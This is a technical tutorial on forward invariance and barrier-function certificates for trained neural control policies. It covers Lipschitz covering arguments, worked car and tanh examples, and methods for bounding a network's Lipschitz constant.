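# Forward invariance certificates for trained neural control policies: what they prove and what they do not

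## Constraints, safe sets and forward invariance

A forward invariance certificate is a proof that a system controlled by a trained neural network never leaves a chosen set of safe states once it is inside. The proof applies to one network with fixed weights and a stated mathematical model of the controlled system.

Engineers train neural networks to steer vehicles, fly drones and balance walking robots. Training adjusts the network's weights until its behaviour earns a high numerical reward (reinforcement learning) or closely matches an expert's recorded actions. Good scores are evidence of how the network behaves in the situations that came up in training and testing, but they don't establish how it behaves elsewhere, and nobody can determine that by reading through the weights.

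An older method from control theory uses a certificate function, a function of the system's state whose properties, if they hold, imply the desired behaviour. The best-known kind is the Lyapunov function, which proves that a system settles at a resting point. Barrier functions prove that the system stays within a set. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) surveys work that applies both kinds to learned controllers, often by training the certificate alongside the controller. Safety is a claim about infinitely many trajectories, each without end. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a certificate replaces this claim with a condition that can be checked on single states.

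### State, policy and closed loop

The state x is the list of numbers that describes the system at one instant. For a car driving straight at a wall two numbers will do: the distance d to the wall and the speed v towards it. The action u is whatever the controller can set, here the strength of braking. The dynamics f give the next state from the current state and the action. The policy π is the trained network, with weights θ, that maps the state to an action. Put the policy into the dynamics and the action drops out as a separate variable:

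x_{k+1} = F(x_k), where F(x) = f(x, π(x)).

F is the closed loop, the system together with its policy. Most of the theory starts with a system that has no random disturbances. In that case, the starting state x₀ determines the whole trajectory x₀, F(x₀), F(F(x₀)) and so on.

In continuous time the closed loop is a differential equation, ẋ = f(x, π(x)), where f returns the state's rate of change, ẋ, instead of the next state. Physical motion is continuous, while control software runs in steps. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, note that discrete models often come from integrating the differential equation over one controller update period. A discrete-time result therefore covers only the states at controller updates, and the motion between updates needs a separate argument.

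### The car and the wall

The constraint set contains all the states that the specification allows. For the car, which must not hit the wall, these are the states with d ≥ 0, but not all of them are safe.

Suppose the car travels at 10 m/s and can brake at no more than 5 m/s². It needs two seconds and 10 metres to stop. If it is 8 metres from the wall, it satisfies the constraint now but will hit the wall at about 4.5 m/s even if it brakes as hard as it can. Hobbs and colleagues make the same point with a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) shows that replanning the braking at every step does not help a cart whose remaining distance is shorter than its minimum stopping distance, because no admissible action then preserves the required clearance. For robots that turn and share space with moving obstacles,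 Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, adds orientation, sensing range and the obstacle's own motion to the factors that matter, alongside speed and braking limits.

With maximum braking a, the car needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. The states from which it can still stop in time are

S = {(d, v) : d ≥ v²/(2a)},

for a car that moves towards the wall or stands still. Under full braking the car never leaves this set: each metre it travels takes one metre off d and also one metre off v²/(2a), so the inequality survives until the car is at rest. Sets with this property are forward-invariant. Formally, S is forward-invariant for the closed loop F if F(x) lies in S for every x in S; in continuous time, if every trajectory that starts in S remains there.

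To support a safety claim, a certificate must show that S is forward-invariant and that S lies within the constraint set. Forward invariance alone is not enough, because the set of all states, including crash states, is forward-invariant under any policy.

The property also belongs to the closed loop, so it changes with the policy. Suppose a second policy brakes at only 4 m/s². A car 11 metres from the wall at 10 m/s is in S, since full braking would stop it in 10 metres, but this policy needs 12.5 metres and hits the wall at about 3.5 m/s. S is therefore not forward-invariant under the weaker policy, although the smaller set d ≥ v²/8 is. Every state in S still has an admissible control that keeps the car in S, and control theorists call a set with this property controlled invariant (or control invariant). The largest controlled invariant set within the constraint set is the viability kernel,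 which for the car is exactly the region on and above the stopping curve. Wang and colleagues compute the corresponding set for a vehicle on a race track, where it shrinks inward from the track's edges as the speed rises.

For a trained network, forward invariance is the property that matters, because the network may not choose a safe action even when one exists.

### Nagumo's condition

In 1942 the mathematician Mitio Nagumo showed that, in continuous time, we can check a closed set for forward invariance by looking only at its boundary, rather than at every trajectory. This works because a continuous trajectory cannot leave the set without passing through the boundary. At every boundary point, the velocity must point into the set or along its edge. *Navigation in Unknown Environments Using Safety Velocity Cones* (2020) states this condition for general closed sets using the tangent cone,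 the collection of all directions at a point that lead inward or run along the boundary.

A smooth boundary makes the condition a short calculation. Let h be a barrier function, non-negative exactly on S, and suppose it is differentiable with a non-zero gradient wherever h = 0. Then, in the form that Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) give in *Control Barrier Functions*, S is forward-invariant if and only if

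ḣ(x) = ∇h(x) · f(x, π(x)) ≥ 0 at every x with h(x) = 0.

For the car, let h = d − v²/(2a). If the policy brakes with strength b, then ḣ = −v(1 − b/a). When the car is moving, this is negative unless b = a, so Nagumo's condition requires full braking at every moving state on the boundary of S. With the bare constraint h = d, the derivative is −v regardless of braking, so no policy can satisfy the condition at a boundary state where the car is moving. *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2021) uses this failure as its motivating example and corrects the function by including the minimum stopping distance.

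Both technical assumptions are needed, though they are easy to overlook. Without the non-zero gradient assumption, the test can pass for a set that is not forward invariant. For example, h = −x³ is non-negative exactly on the set x ≤ 0, but its gradient vanishes at the boundary. If ẋ = 1, the state leaves the set, yet the test passes because ḣ = 0 at x = 0.

The theorem also needs the differential equation to have only one solution from each starting state. Consider ẋ = 2√|x| and the same set x ≤ 0. At x = 0 the velocity is zero, which satisfies the boundary condition, and the solution that stays at zero never leaves the set. But x(t) = t² also solves the equation from x = 0, and it leaves at once. Nagumo first characterises the sets in which at least one solution from each point stays for a while. He then adds an inequality of Lipschitz type, which limits how fast the velocity can change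 with the state, and shows that every solution then stays (Menner and Lavretsky, 2024, *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*). Ames and colleagues assume a locally Lipschitz closed loop for the same reason.

### Barrier conditions

In discrete time the boundary loses its special role. A state well inside S can jump over the edge in a single step, so a check of the boundary alone proves nothing without further argument, and the condition has to hold on the whole set. The usual one is

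h(F(x)) ≥ (1 − α) h(x) for every x in S, with 0 < α ≤ 1.

In one step, h may decrease by at most a fraction α of its current value. With α = 1, the right-hand side is zero and the inequality is the definition of forward invariance. Smaller values of α impose a stronger condition than invariance.

The car example shows how the condition becomes stricter as α decreases. If the controller acts every 0.1 seconds and the car is 15 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, then h = 15 − 10 = 5. Coasting for one step brings the car to 14 metres and h to 4. That passes with α = 1. With α = 0.1 the next value must be at least 4.5, so the car has to start braking, and half strength, 2.5 m/s², is just enough. A small α therefore rules out policies that coast and then brake hard at the last moment, even where they are perfectly safe. At α = 0 the car could never use any of its spare stopping distance. Ames and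 colleagues criticise early barrier methods for a restriction of this kind, since it makes every level set of h invariant along with S. A value strictly between 0 and 1 can also help the system recover from small disturbances that push it out of S. If the inequality also holds somewhat outside S, where h is negative, it drives h back up towards zero.

The continuous-time counterpart limits the rate at which h may fall:

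ḣ(x) ≥ −γ h(x) for every x in S, with γ > 0.

At the boundary, h is zero and this condition becomes Nagumo's condition. Inside the safe set, it gives h(x(t)) ≥ e^(−γt) h(x(0)), and sampling that bound every τ seconds yields the discrete condition with α = 1 − e^(−γτ). Many papers replace γh with a general increasing function of h. Sign conventions also vary. Dawson and colleagues, for example, make h negative on the safe set and reverse the inequalities.

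A control barrier function is a barrier function for controlled invariance. It has to satisfy the barrier inequality for at least one admissible action at each state, so it can be used to design controllers or correct their actions. A certificate for a trained policy has to satisfy the inequality for the action the policy takes.

The discrete condition gives safety for all time by a short induction. Suppose it holds at every state of S, that S lies within the constraint set, and that x₀ is in S. The claim is that for every k the state x_k is in S and

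h(x_k) ≥ (1 − α)^k h(x₀) ≥ 0.

The claim is immediate for k = 0. Suppose it holds for some k. Then x_k is in S, so the barrier condition gives h(x_{k+1}) ≥ (1 − α) h(x_k) ≥ (1 − α)^(k+1) h(x₀). Since h(x₀) ≥ 0 and 1 − α ≥ 0, the right-hand side is non-negative, so x_{k+1} is in S. By induction, the system satisfies its constraints at every tick, however long it runs.

The induction uses the same F, and hence the same weights, at every step. It also uses the condition at x_k, which could be any state in S, so a single state in S where the inequality fails breaks the proof.

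### Simulated runs and soundness

An alternative is to simulate the closed loop from many starting states in S and check whether it ever leaves S. A single run that leaves S disproves forward invariance. Runs that stay inside support the claim but don't prove it, because they cover only finitely many of the infinitely many states in S, each for a limited time.

Suppose the car's network handles every state properly except in a patch one centimetre wide in distance and one centimetre per second high in speed, where it releases the brakes. A million states drawn uniformly from distances up to 100 metres and speeds up to 20 m/s would have about a 5% chance of including one from that patch. Longer runs help, since a trajectory may enter the patch from elsewhere, but no number of runs amounts to a proof. Hobbs and colleagues point out that even a single run can miss a violation, because a computer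 follows a continuous trajectory at finitely many times and the system might leave the set and return between two of them. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) states that clipping a network's outputs at the sampled states during training does not prove that the network respects its limits everywhere, and that without a formal check the result is simulation evidence and should not be called a certificate.

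*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) ranks safety requirements by strength: a method may encourage the system to respect its constraints, ensure that it does so with a given probability, or guarantee that it does. A thousand independent runs without a failure support a claim at the middle level, with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3% for runs of the same length with starting states drawn in the same way. Invariance certificates aim at the strongest level for the finished policy. Keeping the real system within its constraints while it is still gathering data for learning, known as safe exploration, is a separate problem.

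Simulation is not sound. A verification method is sound if every property it reports as true is true. Sound methods can still fail to prove true properties, and most do. In the coasting car example, a policy that brakes late but in time keeps the car in S forever, but a verifier that requires α = 0.1 will not certify it. Failure to certify a policy therefore does not show that it is unsafe. Ames and colleagues prove that for a compact set with a non-zero boundary gradient, forward invariance implies a continuous-time barrier inequality for some increasing function of h, so in principle the conditions exclude no forward invariant set of this kind. In practice, the engineer must fix h and α beforehand and may choose badly.

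Soundness is also relative to the model f. If f assumes the brakes can decelerate the car at 5 m/s² but the real brakes only reach 4 m/s², a correct proof about f does not guarantee that the real car stays safe.

A verifier that tests the barrier condition at finitely many states is sound for the model only if something rules out violations between those states. The training procedure in *Learning Input-Constrained Funnel Controllers from State Trajectory Data* (2026) verifies a related condition only at the sampled points, and extending it to the region around them requires a Lipschitz bound and sufficiently dense samples. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) relies on both for the discrete-time barrier condition.

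## How a Lipschitz bound turns finitely many checks into a proof

A Lipschitz bound limits how quickly the margin in the barrier condition can shrink as the state changes. So if the condition holds with a positive margin at a checked state, it also holds throughout a neighbourhood of that state. If these neighbourhoods together cover S, the condition holds on all of S.

A function g is Lipschitz on a region, with constant L, if |g(x) − g(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ for every pair of states x and y in the region, where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between them. Such a function is continuous, though it may have kinks. If L = 2, moving the state by 0.1 within the region changes g by at most 0.2.

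### The covering theorem

Collect the two sides of the discrete barrier condition into one function, the margin:

r(x) = h(F(x)) − (1 − α) h(x).

The barrier condition holds at x exactly when r(x) ≥ 0. Now suppose that

- every state x in S lies within a distance ε of some checked state x_i (ε is the covering radius);
- |r(x) − r(x_i)| ≤ L_r ‖x − x_i‖ for each such pair;
- r(x_i) ≥ L_r ε at every checked state.

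Then r(x) ≥ 0 at every state of S. To prove it, take any x in S and a checked state x_i within ε of it:

r(x) = r(x_i) + [r(x) − r(x_i)]
≥ r(x_i) − |r(x) − r(x_i)|
≥ r(x_i) − L_r ‖x − x_i‖
≥ r(x_i) − L_r ε
≥ 0.

The second line takes the worst case, in which the whole change in r is downward. The third uses the Lipschitz bound, the fourth uses the covering radius, and the last uses the check itself. Since x could be any state in S, the barrier condition holds throughout S, and the induction from the previous section gives safety at every step.

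This argument doesn't use probability. The checked states can be chosen in any way, and the system need not be likely to visit them, as long as they cover S. In the example of the car whose network releases the brakes in a patch one centimetre wide, r must be very steep for the margin to drop below zero and recover within that centimetre. Any valid L_r is therefore very large, and a grid coarser than the patch can't pass the check.

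Under the theorem, an engineer can make a check pass in three ways: increase the margin, find a smaller valid L_r, or reduce ε. Rescaling h does not help, because multiplying h by ten makes both L_r and the value of r at every state ten times larger.

### Composing the constant

The margin combines the barrier function, the dynamics and the policy, and usually an engineer has a bound for each of these but none for r. The bounds combine by simple rules. For any two states x and y,

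|r(x) − r(y)| ≤ |h(F(x)) − h(F(y))| + (1 − α)|h(x) − h(y)|
≤ L_h ‖F(x) − F(y)‖ + (1 − α) L_h ‖x − y‖
≤ [L_h L_F + (1 − α) L_h] ‖x − y‖,

so L_r ≤ L_h L_F + (1 − α) L_h. The closed loop F needs a similar step, because the state enters the dynamics twice, once directly and once through the policy's action. Change one at a time:

‖F(x) − F(y)‖ ≤ ‖f(x, π(x)) − f(y, π(x))‖ + ‖f(y, π(x)) − f(y, π(y))‖
≤ L_fx ‖x − y‖ + L_fu ‖π(x) − π(y)‖
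≤ (L_fx + L_fu L_π) ‖x − y‖.

Here L_fx bounds how much the dynamics change per unit change in the state with the action held fixed, L_fu bounds how much they change per unit change in the action with the state held fixed, and L_π is the policy's Lipschitz constant. Hence L_F ≤ L_fx + L_fu L_π. Computing L_π for a trained network is a separate problem, covered in the next section. *Safety-Aware Learning-Based Control of Systems with Uncertainty Dependent Constraints* (2022) avoids part of this problem by admitting only policies with a prescribed L_π.

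Both derivations add up changes as if they were all in the same direction. The result is always a valid upper bound, but it may be far above the true Lipschitz constant when the changes partly cancel.

### Where the constants must hold

A Lipschitz constant is valid only on a given region, and it is easy to choose a region that is too small. The proof compares each state x in S with its checked state, so L_F and L_π must hold for those pairs. If all checked states lie in S, constants valid on S suffice. If a grid point falls just outside a curved boundary of S, the region must include that point too. L_fu must hold for every action the policy takes on this region.

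The constant L_h must hold on S and also on a set that contains every possible successor, because the margin contains h(F(x)) and F(x) might lie outside S. Assuming that F(x) lies in S would be circular, since the proof is meant to establish this. We can avoid that assumption by using the union of the balls of radius L_F ε around the computed successors F(x_i), which contains every F(x) because each lies within L_F ε of a computed successor.

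Software often bounds a Lipschitz constant by the largest gradient norm over a region, which limits the change between two points if the straight line between them stays in the region. If S has a hole, the line from x to a checked state x_i may cross it, and a gradient bound computed over S doesn't cover that part of the line. Bounding the gradient over the whole ball of radius ε around each checked state fixes this, because the ball contains the whole line.

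### A worked example

Take a system whose state is a single number, with next state 1.1x + 0.1u. Without control, the state grows by 10% at each step and leaves any bounded interval unless it starts at zero. The policy is u = −3 tanh(x), in effect a network with one neuron, where tanh is an S-shaped function that flattens out towards −1 and 1. Let the specification allow the states from −1 to 1, and let S = [−1, 1], h(x) = 1 − |x| and α = 1. Then

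F(x) = 1.1x − 0.3 tanh(x) and r(x) = 1 − |F(x)|.

This example can be solved exactly. The slope of F rises from 0.8 at x = 0 to 0.974 at x = ±1, so F is increasing and the endpoints of S have the outermost next states. At x = 1 the next state is 1.1 − 0.3 × 0.7616 = 0.8715. The policy therefore keeps S forward-invariant, with the smallest slack, 0.1285, at the endpoints. The question is how many evaluations of r a verifier needs to prove this.

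The constants are L_h = 1, L_fx = 1.1, L_fu = 0.1 and L_π = 3, which is the steepest slope of 3 tanh(x). The composition rule gives L_F ≤ 1.1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.4, and with α = 1 the second term of L_r is zero, so L_r ≤ 1.4. If we divide S into N equal cells and check their centres, every state is within ε = 1/N of a centre, because S has length 2.

With four cells, the centres are ±0.25 and ±0.75, and ε = 0.25, so the required margin is 1.4 × 0.25 = 0.35. At x = 0.75 the next state is 0.825 − 0.3 × 0.6351 = 0.6345, so the margin is r = 0.3655. At x = 0.25 the margin is 0.7985, and the negative centres give the same margins by symmetry. All four margins exceed 0.35, so the check passes. In particular, no state between 0.5 and 1 can have a successor beyond 0.6345 + 0.35 = 0.9845, which is still inside S.

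With three cells, the centres are 0 and ±0.667, ε = 0.333, and the required margin rises to 0.4667. At x = 0.667 the next state is 0.5585 and r = 0.4415, so the check fails. The bound allows a state in the outer cell to have a successor as far out as 0.5585 + 0.4667 = 1.0252. No state in the cell has such a successor, but three evaluations and a Lipschitz constant of 1.4 are not enough to rule it out.

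The number of points depends heavily on the constant. Suppose that a crude method had put L_π at 19 instead of 3, and hence L_F at 3:

| Constant used | Checked states | ε | Required margin | Smallest margin found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.974 (true) | 1 | 1 | 0.974 | 1.000 | pass |
| 1.4 (composed) | 3 | 0.333 | 0.467 | 0.442 | fail |
| 1.4 (composed) | 4 | 0.25 | 0.350 | 0.366 | pass |
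| 3 (loose) | 15 | 0.067 | 0.200 | 0.193 | fail |
| 3 (loose) | 16 | 0.0625 | 0.188 | 0.189 | pass |

With the true Lipschitz constant, a single evaluation at the origin proves the set invariant. For larger constants, the number of evaluations in this example is roughly (L − 0.974)/0.1285, which grows as the bound gets looser and shrinks as the policy's slack increases. The difference between 1 and 16 evaluations is trivial in one dimension, but it multiplies with each added dimension.

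The composed bound is loose here because it ignores the direction in which the policy acts. The policy pushes the state back towards zero, so its contribution reduces the slope of F, but the composition rule adds that contribution. The value 1.4 is the exact constant for a different policy, u = +3 tanh(x), which drives the state away from zero. The composed constant therefore can't distinguish a policy that stabilises the system from one that destabilises it, and only the evaluations of r can.

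A stricter barrier condition requires more points. With α = 0.1, the composed constant rises to 1.4 + 0.9 = 2.3, the margin at the origin falls from 1 to 0.1, and the check needs 23 points. The slope of r never exceeds 0.1 in magnitude in this case, because h(F(x)) and 0.9 h(x) rise and fall almost together, but the composition rule adds their constants. If forward invariance is all the certificate has to establish, α = 1 is the better choice because it needs fewer points.

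### The ε-net proofs for learned barrier functions

Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, used the covering argument in a method for learning barrier functions from data. They credit earlier work that learned a policy and a barrier function together and then verified them with Lipschitz arguments. They added explicit conditions on the data and the margins under which the learned function is valid. They call the checked states an ε-net because every state of the region lies within ε of one of them. Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees*, describe ε-net coverage as arguably the most popular one-shot method for obtaining deterministic guarantees from data.

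The proof by Robey and colleagues uses the covering argument three times, each with its own margin. At samples in a layer around the region where expert data exist, the learned h must be at most −γ_unsafe, so that S cannot extend beyond the data. At samples well inside the region, h must be at least γ_safe, so that S has a guaranteed minimum size. At each expert sample, the continuous-time barrier inequality must hold with margin γ_dyn. In all three cases, the covering radius times the local Lipschitz constant must be at most the margin, and in the surrounding layer it must be strictly less.

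The result of Robey and colleagues differs from the theorem above in two ways that matter for trained policies. First, they hold the expert's action u_i fixed over the whole ball around the sample x_i, which proves only controlled invariance. Certifying a given network also requires bounding how much its action π(x) changes across the ball, which adds the term L_fu L_π. Second, their continuous-time inequality contains the gradient of h, so they also need a Lipschitz constant for that gradient, and they note that few methods can supply one when h is a deep network. The discrete-time version does not need this constant, so it applies to the worked example even though h = 1 − |x| has a kink at zero.

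Robey and colleagues also define the region to be certified from the data, as the union of ε-balls around samples from the expert's demonstrations. The samples therefore cover the region by construction, but the certificate applies only within ε of a sample. An engineer who fixes S in advance has to show separately that the samples cover it.

The three margins are hard to satisfy together. h has to rise steeply between a sample where h ≤ −γ_unsafe and a nearby one where h ≥ γ_safe, which raises its Lipschitz constant and therefore the margins that the check requires. Robey and colleagues resolve this with a buffer, dropping the requirement h ≥ γ_safe at samples close to the unsafe layer, which makes the guaranteed set smaller.

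In Robey and colleagues' two-dimensional experiment, the covering radius was about 0.0167 for the expert samples and 0.033 for the unsafe ones, with margins γ_safe = 0.1, γ_unsafe = 0.3 and γ_dyn = 0.01. Dividing each margin by the corresponding radius gives the largest local Lipschitz constant allowed, which is about 6 for h near the safe samples, 9 for h near the unsafe ones, and only 0.6 for the expression in the barrier inequality. The learned safe set was a ring with radii of roughly 0.23 and 0.4, and they report that all the conditions held.

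However, that verification used the norm of the gradient at each sample as the local constant, while the theorem defines the constant as the steepest change anywhere in the ε-ball around the sample. If the gradient is larger elsewhere in the ball, the check can pass when it should fail. For example, suppose we weaken the policy in the tanh system to u = −1.2 tanh(x) and check only the state x = 0, with ε = 1. The slope of F at zero is 0.98 and the margin there is 1, so the check passes. But from x = 1 the next state is 1.0086, so the system leaves S. The true constant on S is 1.05, and with that value the check fails. On a grid as fine as the one in the experiment, the gradient can vary only a little within each ball, so the error is probably small, but a proof would need a bound on it.

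*Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (Lindemann, Robey and colleagues, 2021) explicitly defines each Lipschitz constant over the ball around its sample. It also extends the conditions to imperfect models and to states estimated from camera images. Sensor error then adds to the covering radius, because a sample's true state may differ from its estimate.

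In discrete time, *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* proves the theorem with the same composed constant, L_h L_F + (1 − α)L_h, and makes productive use of α. The samples must satisfy a strict barrier condition with a small α and an extra margin δ, but the conclusion is a weaker condition with a larger value ᾱ. In the notation used here, the margin for the weaker condition is then at least δ + (ᾱ − α)h(x_i), and the permitted covering radius is

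ε = [δ + (ᾱ − α) h(x_i)] / [L_h L_F + (1 − ᾱ) L_h].

The samples can be far apart deep inside S, where h is large, and need to be dense only near the boundary. When no better method is available, the paper suggests estimating L_F from the largest ratio of output change to input change among sampled pairs of states. The paper acknowledges that this estimate is a lower bound on L_F. The theorem requires an upper bound, so a certificate that relies on the estimate is not a complete proof.

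Other papers use the same reasoning. *Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models* (2022) shows that if a stricter condition holds at the points of a grid, a safe action exists at every state of the continuous space, with correction terms that vanish as the grid becomes finer. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) applies the reasoning to repairing an existing barrier function. It uses separate margins for the initial states, the unsafe states and the barrier condition, and only the last margin involves the closed-loop dynamics.

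Strong and colleagues instead divide the state space into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and use a barrier function that is linear on each one. Its values at the corners determine (1 − α)h(x) exactly everywhere in between, so only the term for the next state needs a Lipschitz margin. They say that exploiting this local structure lets them use less dense data than ε-net methods require.

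### What a failed check means

When the check fails at some x_i, the policy may be unsafe, the Lipschitz bound may be loose, or the grid may be too coarse. The first thing to look at is the sign of r(x_i). If x_i lies in S and r(x_i) is negative, the barrier condition is false there, and neither a better bound nor a finer grid will change that. With α = 1, this means the system leaves S in one step. With a smaller α, it may only mean that h falls faster than the condition allows, and computing h(F(x_i)) shows whether the system also leaves S.

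If r(x_i) is non-negative but below L_r ε, the result is inconclusive and should not be read as a pass, as the unsafe policy u = +3 tanh(x) shows. With three cells, its margins are 1 at the origin and 0.092 at ±0.667. All are positive, so a verifier that tested only for r ≥ 0 would approve the policy, even though it sends the state from 1 to 1.33. The covering theorem requires margins of at least 0.467, so it does not certify this policy. It does not certify the safe policy either, because that policy's margin of 0.4415 is also too small.

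A simple calculation shows whether a tighter bound could make the check pass on the existing grid. The largest constant with which the check would pass is the smallest margin divided by ε, and the true constant can't be smaller than the steepest slope of r between any two checked states. For the safe policy, the check would pass with any constant up to 0.4415/0.333 = 1.32, and the steepest slope between its three checked states is 0.84. A tighter valid bound could therefore work, and the true constant, 0.974, is small enough. For the unsafe policy, the check would pass only with a constant below 0.28, but the observed slope is already 1.36. No valid single constant can make that check pass, so the only useful step is to refine the grid. With four cells, the check finds a violation at x = 0.75, where the margin is −0.016.

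Refinement eventually settles nearly every case. Suppose that the checked states lie in S. If the margin is at least s > 0 on all of S, the check must pass once ε ≤ s/L_r. If the margin is −v at some state, with v > 0, then once ε < v/L_r the nearest checked state also has a negative margin, which reveals the failure. In the example, s = 0.1285 and the composed constant 1.4 guarantee that 11 cells suffice, although four were enough. A loose bound doesn't prevent a proof, but it increases the number of checks needed, which may become infeasible in high dimensions.

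The exception is a policy with no slack. With u = −1.313 tanh(x), the successor of 1 is 1, up to rounding in the coefficient. S is forward-invariant, but the margin at its edge is zero, so the check fails for every N, even with the true Lipschitz constant. The remedy is to choose a slightly different S or retrain the policy to have some slack.

Retraining is also the usual response in the literature to checks that fail for other reasons. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* proposes adding the failed state to the training data. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, which uses a different kind of certificate, proposes retraining with an additional penalty, changing the architecture or starting again from a certified linear controller. Retraining can make the check pass even when the policy was already safe, because it enlarges the margin,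 but it is wasteful if the check failed because the bound was several times too large.

Lindemann and colleagues adjust their margins and other settings and repeat the procedure until the conditions are "satisfactorily" satisfied, but they concede that satisfying all of them may not be possible in practice. In their driving simulations, one run on a course that had supplied no training data ended in a collision. They don't say whether an unmet condition caused it. The theorem requires every condition to hold, because if the margin falls short at one checked state, the barrier condition remains unproved in the ball around it, and a trajectory that enters that ball may leave S.

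## Bounding the Lipschitz constant of a trained network

The composition rule needs an upper bound L_π on the policy's Lipschitz constant, which can be calculated from the trained network's weights without any experiment. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) notes that the exact constant is NP-hard to compute. Every known exact method can take exponentially long as the network grows, so engineers use upper bounds.

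The bound has to cover everything between the state and the action, including the rescaling that software often applies to a network's inputs and outputs. If the software divides a state variable by 0.1 before the network and multiplies the output by 5, L_π can be 50 times the network's own constant. The bound must also use the same norm as the covering radius. Most methods below use Euclidean distance, in which a radius measured as the largest change in any of n coordinates can be up to √n times larger.

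### The product of layer norms

A feed-forward network repeats two operations. It multiplies its input by a weight matrix and adds a bias, then applies an activation function to each resulting number. The common activation functions ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and tanh have slopes between 0 and 1, so they never enlarge a difference between two inputs. Biases cancel when we subtract one input's result from another's. A weight matrix W enlarges a difference by at most its spectral norm ‖W‖₂, which is its largest singular value. With weight matrices W⁰ to W^ℓ, this gives

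L_π ≤ ‖W⁰‖₂ ‖W¹‖₂ ⋯ ‖W^ℓ‖₂.

The calculation needs only the weights and one singular value per layer. It takes very little compute and always gives a valid bound, but the bound can be loose even for a tiny network. For example, the network relu(x) + relu(−x) computes |x|, whose true constant is 1. Its weight matrices are the column (1, −1) and the row (1, 1), each with norm √2, so the bound is 2. The second matrix enlarges a difference by √2 only if both neurons change by the same amount in the same direction, which never happens here because only one neuron is active on each side of zero.

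The gap between the product of layer norms and the true Lipschitz constant can multiply with depth, because each norm measures a layer's worst-case amplification even if the previous layer never produces the difference that causes it. Applying |x| ten times still gives |x|, with constant 1, but the product of norms for the ten-layer network is 2¹⁰ = 1024. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites published gaps from a factor of 100 to more than 10²⁰. The largest comes from a 100-layer network with random weights, where a factor of 1.6 per layer is enough to produce it.

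Kuang and colleagues also identify causes of a loose bound that are unrelated to depth. The function relu(−1000 relu(1000x)) is zero everywhere, yet its product of norms is a million. In a ReLU network, dividing a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and multiplying its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the function unchanged, but can make the product arbitrarily large. This rescaling is easy to reverse. For a three-layer network trained to recognise handwritten digits, they reduced the product from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds by searching for the best rescaling. A semidefinite programming method took almost five minutes to reach 17.88.

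### Semidefinite programming

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, LipSDP. Suppose a neuron's input changes by Δz and its output by Δv. A slope between 0 and 1 means that

Δv (Δz − Δv) ≥ 0.

LipSDP multiplies each neuron's inequality by a non-negative number and adds the results. It chooses the multipliers so that the sum proves that the squared change in the output is at most ρ times the squared change in the input. Finding the smallest ρ for which such multipliers exist is a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem that standard solvers can handle. The Lipschitz bound is √ρ.

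For |x| the proof fits on one line. Let x change by Δ, so that the two neurons' inputs change by Δ and −Δ, and let their outputs change by a and b. Then

Δ² − (a + b)² = (Δ − a + b)² + 2a(Δ − a) + 2b(−Δ − b) ≥ 0.

The first term on the right is a square, and the other two are nonnegative by the neurons' slope inequalities. Hence |a + b| ≤ |Δ|, and LipSDP finds the true Lipschitz constant, 1.

LipSDP-Neuron uses one multiplier per neuron, while LipSDP-Layer uses one per layer, which makes it faster but less accurate. For one hidden layer of 500 neurons, Fazlyab and colleagues report that LipSDP-Neuron took about 5 seconds and LipSDP-Layer about 3. For 3,000 neurons, the times were about 12 and 8 minutes, respectively. The researchers also handled 50,000 neurons in 500 layers, in 12 and 4 minutes, by splitting the network into five-layer pieces and multiplying the pieces' bounds. Multiplying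 the bounds brings back some of the looseness of the layer product.

LipSDP's third and most accurate variant, LipSDP-Network, is not sound. It also applies the slope limits to the difference between two neurons, and *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020) shows by counterexample that this step is wrong. For example, if the inputs of two ReLU neurons move from 0 and −2 to 1 and 0, the inputs change by 1 and 2, and the outputs by 1 and 0. The difference between the input changes is −1 and the difference between the output changes is +1, which gives a slope of −1, outside the ReLU limits of 0 and 1. A certificate should therefore rely only on the variants without this coupling. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) restricts its multipliers in this way for the same reason.

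Fazlyab and colleagues support their claim of tightness by comparing their bounds with ‖W^ℓ ⋯ W⁰‖₂, the norm of the product of the weight matrices, which they treat as a lower bound on the true constant. But this norm can exceed the true constant. It equals a million for the function above that is zero everywhere. No method that uses only the weights and the slope range can guarantee a bound below this norm, because a network with no activation functions also satisfies those slope limits. Their comparison therefore shows that such methods can improve little on these bounds for the networks they tested, but the true constants could still be lower.

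One thing these methods ignore is the biases. Consider

relu(x − b₁) − relu(x − b₂) + relu(x − b₃).

The true constant is 1 when the thresholds are 0, 1 and 2, because the slope switches between 0 and 1. It rises to 2 when the thresholds are 0, 2 and 1, because two positive terms are then active together. LipSDP gives 2 in both cases, since the weights are identical, and the product of norms gives 3. Kuang and colleagues prove that for ReLU and tanh this kind of gap can grow in proportion to the width of a layer, and therefore exponentially with depth.

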